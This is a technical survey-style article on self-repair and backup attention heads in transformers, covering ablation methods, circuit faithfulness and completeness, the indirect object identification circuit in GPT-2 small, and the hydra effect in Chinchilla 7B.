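# Redundant components, backup attention heads and self-repair in transformer circuits

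## Circuits, ablation and self-repair

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Much of it concerns the transformer, the architecture of nearly all language models. One of its standard tools is ablation, in which researchers switch off some part of the model and see how the output changes. If the output gets much worse, the part mattered. But a part can matter even if the output barely changes, because many transformers show self-repair, in which later parts of the network behave differently once an earlier part is gone and make up for some or most of the loss.

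The effect first turned up in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and traced it to a set of attention heads, three of which copy the right name to the output. When they removed all three at once, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the same three heads and found that the preference changed by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. In both experiments, the model kept most of its preference for "Mary" without the heads that normally copy the name.

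### A running sum

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It starts as an encoding of the token. The parts of the model that read from the stream, compute something and add their results back are called components. The stream does no computing of its own; at any depth it is the sum of the starting vector and everything components have written so far. A component in layer 10 can therefore read what a component in layer 2 wrote, unless something in between has written the negative of it.

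Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. At each position, a head distributes its attention over the current and earlier tokens, reads the residual stream at the positions it attends to, and adds a transformed copy to the stream at its own position. Separate weight matrices determine where a head attends and what it copies. In the IOI sentence, a head can attend from the final "to" back to "Mary" and write a vector that raises the score of "Mary". Ablation doesn't change any of these weights. If a later head behaves differently after an ablation, it is because the stream it reads has changed. With the same weights, it may now attend to a different word, for instance.

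The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers alternate with the attention layers and process each position separately. Each MLP layer passes a position's vector through its neurons (3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small) and adds the result to the residual stream.

After the last layer, a normalization step divides the stream by a measure of its size, and a final matrix converts it into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to sum to one gives probabilities. Work on IOI mostly reports the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

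In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to probability because it matches the additive structure of the residual stream. A component that writes 1 unit for "Mary" adds 1 to the logit difference regardless of what other components write. But adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

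The normalization complicates this slightly. Its divisor depends on the whole stream, so removing one component rescales the contributions of all the others. When researchers compute a single component's contribution, they usually hold the divisor at its original value, which makes the logit an exact sum of the contributions.

### Circuits, and what removing a part means

A component can read what any earlier layer wrote, so one can draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another's input. A circuit is a subgraph that carries out some behaviour, such as picking "Mary". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives the two usual tests of a circuit. Removing the circuit should damage the behaviour (necessity), and the circuit alone should reproduce it (sufficiency). Both tests use ablation, since testing the circuit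 alone means ablating everything outside it. Any claim about a circuit is therefore relative to the ablation method, and several methods are in use.

A component outputs $c(x)$ on prompt $x$. Zero ablation replaces $c(x)$ with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with $c(x')$, the component's output on another prompt $x'$ drawn at random.

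Zero ablation is the crudest of these because zero is an arbitrary value. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every prompt and later components depend on that vector as a constant, setting it to zero does damage unrelated to the particular prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, separates a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The paper still uses zero ablation in its experiments, as a deliberately harsh test. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation and averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead of the usual two. The replacement value therefore keeps the information that the head is outputting a name, but not which name.

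Resample ablation inserts a value that the component actually produces on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer such replacements partly because they tend to keep the model closer to its ordinary states. But the inserted value also carries information about the wrong prompt.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, split the harm from replacing a component's output into deletion, the loss of information about the prompt, and spoofing, the insertion of misleading or incoherent information that later components process. Only deletion reflects how much the component mattered. To estimate the size of the spoofing effect, they searched for the constant that least damages the model's predictions when it replaces the component's output. For the median component on IOI, that constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33%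 as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage that the standard methods cause on this task is spoofing. These figures need some care where backups exist, because a constant tuned to preserve the predictions may do so partly by activating backups.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

An ablation does two things at once. It takes away what the component wrote, and it changes what every later component reads. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use definitions from the theory of causal inference to keep these apart. Let $Y$ be the logit of interest, $z$ and $z'$ the component's normal and replacement outputs, and $m$ and $m'$ the outputs of all the other components before and after the ablation. Then

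$$\text{total effect} = Y(z', m') - Y(z, m)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(z', m) - Y(z, m)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(z, m') - Y(z, m)$$

An ordinary ablation experiment measures the total effect, since everything downstream can change in response. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter freezes all other components at their original values, so that only the ablated component's own term in the sum changes. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the component's normal output and gives the others the values they would have had after the ablation.

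McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of ablation was less damaging than the direct effect in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. They had expected it to be at least as damaging, because ablating a component removes its own contribution and may also break later components that need its output.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the gap into a measure. They use "direct effect" for the amount a head itself writes towards the correct token, which is positive when the head helps. One gets it by multiplying the head's output by the row of the final matrix that belongs to that token, with the normalization held fixed. Their measure is

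$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change that the ablation brings about. In their example a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Resample ablation takes that to about zero, a change of −0.5, but the correct token's logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Something after the head has supplied 0.3 of the 0.5 that went missing.

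The measure can be negative. If the head had been raising the correct answer's logit, a negative value means that the logit fell by more than the head's own contribution, which Rushing and Nanda treat as downstream breakage rather than repair. If the head had been lowering that logit, a negative value indicates compensation, because the later changes push the logit back down. The measure gives the net effect of everything that changed after the head, including normalization, but does not show what changed or why. The name "self-repair" should not suggest a purpose. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were intentionally repairing themselves, but gave up that assumption when they found that part of the effect was a by-product of normalization.

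An invented example with two components shows the pattern at its cleanest. Component A writes 3 units towards the right answer. Component B, in a later layer, writes 0 while A is present and 2.7 when A is gone. Nothing else bears on the answer, so the intact output is 3. Removing A leaves 2.7, a cost of 0.3. Removing B costs 0. Removing both costs the full 3. In terms of the definitions, ablating A has a direct effect of −3, an indirect effect of +2.7 and a total effect of −0.3, with self-repair of 2.7. (The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the output is a plain sum. In a real network they need not.)

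A is a primary component and B is its backup. A researcher who removed components one at a time would measure only a tenth of A's real contribution and none of B's. B would look exactly like a component D that always writes 0. Gong and colleagues formalize this in a small theorem. In the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can match in their activation, the output's sensitivity to them and the effect of ablating each alone, and then no score built from those measurements can distinguish them. Joint removal can distinguish them, because the effects of removing A and B separately add up to 0.3, while removing them together has an effect of 3.

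### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues had already found backup components when they defined their criteria for a good circuit explanation, and the criteria reflect this. Let $M$ be the whole model, $F(C)$ the average logit difference when circuit $C$ runs with everything outside it ablated, and $C \setminus K$ the circuit with a set of components $K$ also removed.

Faithfulness requires that the circuit alone performs about as well as the model, so that

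$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. Completeness requires that circuit and model stay alike under further damage: for every subset $K$ of $C$,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Faithfulness is the case where $K$ is empty. Minimality requires that every component $v$ in the circuit earns its place under some removal of others: for each $v$ there should be a set $K$ of other components in $C$ such that

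$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. (The formula in the paper's main text leaves $K$ out of the first term, evidently by a slip; the caption to its plot of minimality scores has it as here.)

Their example is a model that runs two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, in parallel. The circuits share no components, and an OR operation combines their outputs, so the model gives the right answer if either circuit does. Each circuit is serial, so losing any one component breaks it. Let $F$ be 1 when the model gives the right answer and 0 otherwise.

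$C_1$ and $C_2$ are each faithful, since $F(C_1) = F(C_2) = F(M) = 1$, but neither is complete. To test $C_1$, take $K = C_1$. The circuit without $K$ is empty and scores 0, while the model without $K$ still contains $C_2$ and scores 1, which is the largest possible gap. The same argument with the labels exchanged shows that $C_2$ is incomplete.

The union $C_1 \cup C_2$ is complete. It contains every component that affects the answer, so removing any subset $K$ from both the union and the model leaves the same working components in each. The union is also minimal, even though removing any single component changes nothing on its own. For a component $v$ in $C_1$, let $K = C_2$. With $C_2$ removed, only $C_1$ produces the answer, so also removing $v$ lowers $F$ from 1 to 0. The same argument applies to a $v$ in $C_2$, with $K = C_1$.

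$C_1$ alone also passes the minimality test, because removing any link makes it fail. Minimality therefore gives no reason to prefer the union to either half, and the choice depends entirely on completeness. Completeness is also the hardest criterion to check. A circuit of 26 heads, the size Wang and colleagues found for IOI, has about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample of them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) attributes incompleteness in discovered circuits largely to OR structures of this kind.

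The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, since it and the full model both score 3. The circuit {B} is 90% faithful, because running B alone means ablating A, which switches B on. A component that contributes nothing in the intact model can therefore appear to explain most of the model's behavior. Both circuits fail the completeness criterion. With $K$ = {A}, the circuit {A} drops to 0 while the model still scores 2.7. With $K$ = {B}, the circuit {B} drops to 0 while the model still scores 3. Only {A, B} is complete.

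Whether an explanation should include B is debatable. Wang and colleagues want both halves of the OR model in the explanation because the model's computation uses both. This reason does not apply to B, which the intact model does not use. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, discuss a similar case in which one node inhibits its own substitute. They call requiring an explanation to include every backup a design decision, with arguments for and against it.

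They also show that a "minimal" circuit is not necessarily the smallest. Suppose one node does the task by itself, and two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Removing only one of the pair makes the sum wrong, so each counts as needed, even though removing both leaves the sum unchanged.

### Parallel parts, dormant backups and released opposition

Researchers speak of redundancy or backup behaviour when an ablation has less effect than they expected. At least three arrangements can produce this result.

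In the OR model both circuits are active all the time, so ablating one can have no effect even without self-repair. For example, components S and T might each send a signal to a later component G, which writes 3 towards the answer if at least one signal arrives. Removing S does not change G's output, because T's signal still arrives. No component has changed its behaviour, and self-repair by Rushing and Nanda's formula is 0, since S itself wrote nothing towards the answer and the logit did not move.

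A dormant backup such as B does change its behaviour, from silence to activity.

Self-repair can also occur when removing a component removes the opposition to it. Rushing and Nanda describe a component P that writes $x$ towards an answer and a later component N that reads P and writes $-0.7x$, for a net $0.3x$. If $x$ is 3, N writes −2.1 and the output is 0.9. Removing P also reduces N's output to 0, so the total output falls by only 0.9, although P's direct effect is 3. The difference of 2.1 counts as self-repair, even though no other component has taken over P's role.

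| Arrangement | Intact output | Without S, A or P | Without T, B or N | Without both | Self-repair when S, A or P goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel parts (S and T) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dormant backup (A and B) | 3 | 2.7 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Counterweight (P and N) | 0.9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.1 |

The self-repair figures for A and P are close, but the answer survives the removal of A and disappears when P is removed. McGrath and colleagues give two toy functions in which the resemblance is exact, because removing a signal leaves the output of each unchanged. In one function, a second term always cancelled the signal, so the output was zero all along. In the other, a substitute appears when the signal is missing and keeps the output at full strength. Telling such cases apart requires examining the second component before the first is removed. Removing N from the intact model raises the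 output from 0.9 to 3, while removing B has no effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. The comparison fits the results of a single ablation, but not those of another common experiment, in which researchers run the model on a corrupted prompt and copy in single activations from a normal run to see which of them restore the answer. With an OR gate, copying in either S or T is enough to restore it. But B outputs 0 in a normal run, so copying in its output restores nothing. The experiment can find B only if A is already missing.

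## Backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across the backup heads late in their work on IOI. After tracing the task from the output back to the earliest layers, they removed the heads that copy the name to check that there were no others. They found more, which their search had missed because these heads contributed so little in the intact model.

### The task

An IOI prompt has two clauses. The first introduces two people ("When Mary and John went to the store"), and the second mentions one of them again and stops before the recipient ("John gave a drink to"). Mary, the indirect object, has appeared once, and John, the subject, twice. A program could therefore solve the task in three steps without understanding the sentence:

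1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does essentially this. They generated prompts from 15 templates, filled with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every filler is a single token, and either name can come first. The model scored the indirect object above the subject on 99.3% of prompts, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, since many other words can follow "to". The circuit accounts for the choice between the two names, which is only part of what determines the next word.

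### From the repeated name to the answer

Their main tool was path patching. They ran the model on an IOI prompt but replaced one head's output, along chosen paths only, with its output on a matching prompt that has three unrelated names. All other heads kept their original outputs, so the change in the logit difference measured the importance of those paths. The outputs of MLP layers along the paths could still change, so a "direct" effect includes what later MLPs do with the head's output. This definition is slightly broader than the one McGrath and colleagues use.

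Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found the following heads. The first number is the layer and the second is the head within that layer, both counted from 0.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
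| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their scores |

The name movers act at the final "to", where on average they place 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position, passed it through a head's copying weights and the unembedding matrix, and looked for the name among the five highest-scoring tokens. The name appeared there more than 95% of the time for each name mover, against less than 20% for an average head. The two negative heads pass the same test with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues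 speculate that these heads hedge the model's prediction, which would limit the loss when it is wrong.

The name movers would copy "John" just as readily if they attended to it. The S-inhibition heads prevent this. They attend from the final position to the second "John" and write information that changes what the name movers attend to. Part of that information is the name itself, and part is the position of its first mention. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts, some with different names in the same positions and some with the positions swapped. The resulting logit difference was close to

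$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the swapped one, and $t$ is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position therefore mattered more than identity. With both reversed, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

Earlier heads supply the position. Duplicate-token heads find the first "John" directly, while induction heads find it using information that previous-token heads wrote at the next word. The model therefore has two ways to find the position even before any backup heads become active.

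These 18 heads and the eight backups make up the 26-head circuit in the first version of the paper, though Wang and colleagues give 28 in their conference abstract. The circuit includes no MLP layers because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running in all their tests of it. The model does need them, since removing every MLP layer after the first took the logit difference to −1.1.

### Removing the name movers

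Since every class contained several heads with similar roles, Wang and colleagues suspected there might be more name movers than the three they had found. They removed all three at once, which caused only the 5% drop mentioned earlier.

They then repeated the path patching with the three heads still missing. Heads that had pushed the output slightly towards "Mary" before were now the main contributors. Both negative heads pushed against "Mary" less than before, and 10.7 now pushed towards it. Backup heads therefore only partly explain why the fall was small, since the change in the negative heads also made up some of the loss.

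The number eight comes from a cut-off. Wang and colleagues kept the heads that belonged to no other class and that moved the logit difference by more than 2% after the removal. They call this choice arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

The eight backup heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four resemble weak name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John". The table lists this behaviour alongside results from the minimality test, in which Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone, removed the three name movers, and then removed six backups one after another. For the last two heads in the table, they first removed all the other name movers, backups and negative heads.

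| Backup | Behaviour in the intact model | Logit difference before and after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 2.11 → 1.88 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 1.88 → 1.65 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 1.65 → 1.49 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 1.49 → 1.37 |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and copies it | 1.37 → 0.95 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | 0.95 → 0.81 |
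| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.45 → 0.41 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | 0.45 → 0.41 |

(These figures are better for comparing heads with one another than with the rest of the paper. The same set of results puts the whole circuit at 2.62, while the faithfulness test puts it at about 3.10.)

The largest fall came from removing 11.2, which favours the wrong name in the intact model. It must have been helping "Mary" by the time it was removed, so its behaviour in the intact model was a poor guide to its value as a backup. Removing head 9.0, which looks like a name mover even in the intact model, caused almost no further fall. However, all these numbers depend on the order in which the heads were removed.

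Backup heads can also be partly active in the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that head 10.6 places 0.29 of its attention on the indirect object in the intact model, and that its direct contribution grows from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. A weight analysis in *Copy Suppression* (2023) suggests that the name movers' output keeps backup heads from attending to the indirect object, so removing the name movers lets the backup heads attend to it.

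The reason models have backup heads is less clear. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step and so might favour models with redundant components. They did not test the guess, and McGrath and colleagues later found compensation in a model trained without dropout.

### Testing the circuit

Run alone, the 26-head circuit had a logit difference of 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56. For the completeness test, Wang and colleagues chose the sets $K$ in three ways: at random, one whole class at a time, and by a greedy search for the sets that would make the circuit and the model differ most. At each step, the search sampled ten of the remaining heads and removed the one with the largest effect.

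The random sets and the whole classes produced only small gaps, but the greedy search produced gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. So after some removals, the circuit is of very little use for predicting what the model will do.

The sets are hard to interpret. One contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. But all four sets that the paper prints include at least one induction head and at least one previous-token head, and only one includes a backup name mover. This suggests that the circuit's largest omissions may involve how the model detects the repeated name, and that finding more name movers would not fix them, though four sets are too few to be sure.

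For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a smaller, 13-head circuit from the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. It had no backups or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it scored slightly better on faithfulness than the circuit twice its size.

One reason may be that the circuit's omissions cancel out. Removing both negative heads from the full circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, while removing backup heads after the name movers lowered it. A circuit without either kind of head can therefore come close to the right average despite missing parts of the mechanism. The score also compares averages over all prompts, so a circuit's logit difference can be too high on some prompts and too low on others without hurting the score.

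The faithfulness score alone gives no reason to prefer the larger circuit or to look for backups. When the name movers are removed, the full model keeps most of its preference for "Mary", but the 13-head circuit has no name-copying heads left. The smaller circuit was much less complete than the larger one in tests that removed heads at random or by class, but the two were about equally bad under the greedy search.

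The reason to include the backups is therefore that the 26-head circuit better describes a model that has lost its name movers. The tests don't show that it better describes the intact model, and neither circuit is complete by Wang and colleagues' definition.

### The same heads on other text

In a footnote, Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that backup heads have other uses, which would be less surprising than if they were spare parts that wait for a failure. They write that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts may look redundant to someone who studies only a narrow selection of the training text. For instance, two heads could both copy names but be needed in different contexts.

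In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) looked for name-copying heads without running the model on any prompts. They multiplied each name's embedding by a head's copying weights and then by the unembedding matrix. This gives the score the head would assign to every token in the vocabulary if it attended only to that name. They counted a head as a name copier if the name itself scored highest for at least 15% of names. In GPT-2 small, they found all three name movers and 21 other heads, including six of the eight backups.

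Most of the backups can copy names whether or not other heads have been removed, but where they attend varies. Head 8.11, which is not in the IOI circuit, has weights that copy 88% of names. It copied only 23% of them at the end of a sentence such as "This is a document about John", but 92% when the prompt was a list in which each name appears twice. A researcher who looked at only one kind of sentence could easily dismiss such a head.

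Head 10.10 is a backup name mover on IOI, but in the intact model it is a primary component for predicting acronyms. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied how GPT-2 small completes a phrase like "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" with "WVZ", using 800 made-up acronyms so that the model could not have memorized the answers. When they replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt with a different current word, four heads mattered for all three letters: 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. These heads attend to the capital letter of the next word and copy it. Head 9.9, a name mover on IOI, is a primary component on both tasks.

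In larger models too, heads that copy names can copy other words. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium and compared it with the circuit for a task about the colours of objects. The two circuits shared 25 of their 32 most important heads, and most of the heads that copied names in one task copied colour words in the other.

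Even on IOI, a head's status can change with training. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences. After three epochs, head 10.10 behaved like a regular name mover, its direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8, and removing it now triggered self-repair. "Backup" therefore describes a head's role in one task and one version of a model, and in the case of 10.10 we need not assume that training produced a spare.

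### Prompts outside the templates

Under the three-step algorithm, the model drops every repeated name, so repeating "Mary" as well should leave it with no answer. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two clauses. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the subject 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect, so the drop came from repeating Mary's name and not from the longer prompt. The model still chose correctly on about three prompts in four, which the algorithm does not explain.

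Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on prompts of this kind. "Mary" appears twice in one version and three times in another. The circuit did better than the model on these prompts, although they had expected it to fail.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit as a share of the model | Circuit with added edges |
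|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 |

The original circuit has a path from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from a second "Mary", because the original prompts never repeated "Mary". Testing the circuit involves ablating everything outside it, which blocks the information that "Mary" is also repeated, so the S-inhibition heads suppress "John" every time. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it attends mostly to "John". Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the label S2 for the subject's second mention. Because the test removes the difficulty from the prompt, a high score for the circuit is not evidence that it explains the model.

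Nainani and colleagues restored the missing paths by adding 10 edges to the original 110 for the first variant and 20 for the second. The circuit's performance then fell to 77% of the model's on the first variant and 78% on the second. The circuit still used all 26 heads, and path patching on the new prompts again identified the same name movers and S-inhibition heads. Previous-token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name comes first, and both the model and the circuit did better when that name was "Mary".

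This is good evidence that the main chain of heads carries over to the new prompts, but weaker evidence about the backups, because path patching in an intact model missed them the first time. Testing whether the same eight heads would take over on these prompts would require removing the name movers again.

A small forum experiment from 2026 suggests that repetition alone is not enough to suppress a name. It compared 128 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one mentioned "Mary Park" and the other "Cedar Park". The duplicate-token heads responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly as to a repeated subject. But the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John", and the logit difference fell by only 0.23 on average. The second step of the algorithm, "drop any name that occurs more than once", is evidently too simple, although the experiment did not establish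 what rule the S-inhibition heads follow instead.

GPT-2 small can also fail on IOI prompts without any extra names. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) reproduced the backup behaviour by ablating whole groups of heads, and also measured how often the unaltered model prefers the right name. It did so 97.7% of the time on eight standard templates and 86.7% of the time on eight newly written ones. On the worst of the new templates, the figure was 57.8%, not far above chance. The intact model has much less of a preference to restore on sentences like those, so how self-repair works on them is a separate question from how it works on the original 15 templates.

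## The hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

Wang and colleagues left open what causes backup behaviour and whether it occurs outside IOI. McGrath and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, took up both questions the following year. They had been trying to automate ablation studies, and this led them to study how a network's computation changes under repeated ablation. They tested factual recall in a model with 7 billion parameters, more than 50 times as many as GPT-2 small.

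*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* reports that removing one attention layer can cause a later attention layer to write more towards the same answer. The paper names this the hydra effect, after the monster of Greek myth that grows new heads in place of lost ones. According to a footnote, the comparison is loose because sometimes only one head grows in importance, and on average the model doesn't fully compensate for the loss.

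### The experiment

The model belongs to DeepMind's Chinchilla family and has 32 layers, each with an attention layer and then an MLP layer. The prompts are unfinished statements such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the right continuation is "baseball". McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 of them and give their source as Counterfact, a dataset for testing methods that edit facts in language models. (The source may be a different file. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, count exactly 1,209 records in Known-Facts, which comes from the same line of research. Both consist of short factual statements, so the difference probably matters little.)

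For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues tracked the logit of the model's highest-scoring token at the last position, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Unlike the logit difference in IOI, this measure does not compare the token with a specific competing answer.

"The Hydra Effect" first measured the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer in the intact model, with the final normalization held at its original value. It then resample-ablated one layer at a time at the last position, recomputed everything downstream, and measured the direct effects again. The difference between the two measurements shows how much each later layer's contribution changed.

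Each ablation used replacements from 15 other prompts, because a single replacement is noisy. On average, the replacements brought the ablated layer's direct effect to about zero, but individual ones varied a lot. This procedure averages the results after inserting each output separately, whereas mean ablation inserts an averaged output.

### Smaller losses than expected

McGrath and colleagues had expected that ablating a layer would lower the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct effect. Ablating the earliest layers lowered it by more than that. These layers contribute almost nothing to the logit directly, but removing them does a lot of damage because so much of the later computation depends on their output.

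In most layers and on most prompts, however, the ablation had a smaller effect. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, which have few layers after them that could respond to the ablation.

The expectation assumes that later layers use the signal in ways that favour the answer. The assumption fails if a later layer responds to the signal for "baseball" by lowering that word's score, or if the signal keeps a later layer from writing "baseball" itself. McGrath and colleagues found evidence of both effects.

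### More writing and less erasing

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more to the top token's logit than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Layer 20 might also have been supplying information that later layers normally get from layer 18. They point out that distinguishing this from an effect on the logit alone would require ablating several layers at once.

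The MLP layers responded differently. In the intact model, many late MLP layers lower the top token's score, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After the ablation, these layers still lowered it, but by less. The MLP contributions kept the same pattern across the network but became smaller.

They describe the two patterns with a toy model. A signal $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and the output is

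$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

where $f$ stands for whatever comes later. The two toy functions mentioned earlier are choices of $f$ that leave $y$ unchanged when an experimenter sets $x$ to 0. One is erasure:

$$f(x, u) = -x$$

The other is self-repair:

$$f(x, u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $u = 3$, erasure gives 3 − 3 = 0 before the ablation and 0 − 0 = 0 after it. Self-repair gives 3 + 0 = 3 before and 0 + 3 = 3 after.

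Erasure needs only $x$, but self-repair also needs $u$, because the later component has to produce the answer without the signal. For layer 20 to compensate for layer 18, it must have some other way to obtain the fact that Honus Wagner played baseball.

### The compensatory effect

To go beyond examples, McGrath and colleagues added up all the downstream changes. For an ablation of attention layer $m$ in a model with $L$ layers, the compensatory effect is

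$$\text{CE} = \sum_{l=m+1}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(\text{attention}_l) + \sum_{l=m}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(\text{MLP}_l)$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is a layer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect before. The second sum starts at $m$ because the MLP layer with that number comes after the attention layer. For an ablated MLP layer, both sums start at $m+1$. The formula is close to the self-repair measure that Rushing and Nanda later used, but it has no separate term for changes in the final normalization.

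McGrath and colleagues computed this for every layer and prompt, then fitted a straight line for each attention layer relating the direct effect to the compensatory effect. The fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. So at that layer, how much the layer contributes on a given prompt predicts the size of the downstream response quite well.

The share of the loss that the model recovered depends on the slope of the line, not on the 92% figure. If later layers made up exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt, the line would explain 100% of the variance but have a slope of only 0.1. The slopes were below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation there was incomplete. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer that had been adding 2 units would then lower the logit by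 about 0.6.

The type of response also depends on the depth of the ablated layer. After ablations in early layers, changes in later attention layers play a considerably larger part. By layer 22, the MLP response is the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response comes from MLP layers that erase less. The 92% figure therefore mostly reflects reduced erasure, although McGrath and colleagues attribute it to the hydra effect. It is poor evidence that attention layers take over from one another, which is what the name suggests.

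### Which measure to believe

The layer adds 2 units directly, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.6. If a backup supplied the missing 1.4 after the ablation, the ablation understates the layer's contribution. But if late MLP layers were already subtracting 1.4, like component N in the earlier example, the ablation correctly measures the layer's net contribution and the direct effect overstates it.

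In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found this second problem in a 4-layer transformer. Some of its attention heads consistently removed what earlier heads had written, so measurements of the earlier heads' direct effects could mislead. McGrath and colleagues draw a similar lesson for work that interprets a layer by converting its output into token scores. If later layers partly undo that output, its direct effect doesn't fully describe its effect on the model's prediction.

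There is good evidence that some layers oppose others even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven open model families, many layers partly reversed the output of the layer before. The cosine similarity between neighbours' outputs averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. MLP layers did most of the reversing.

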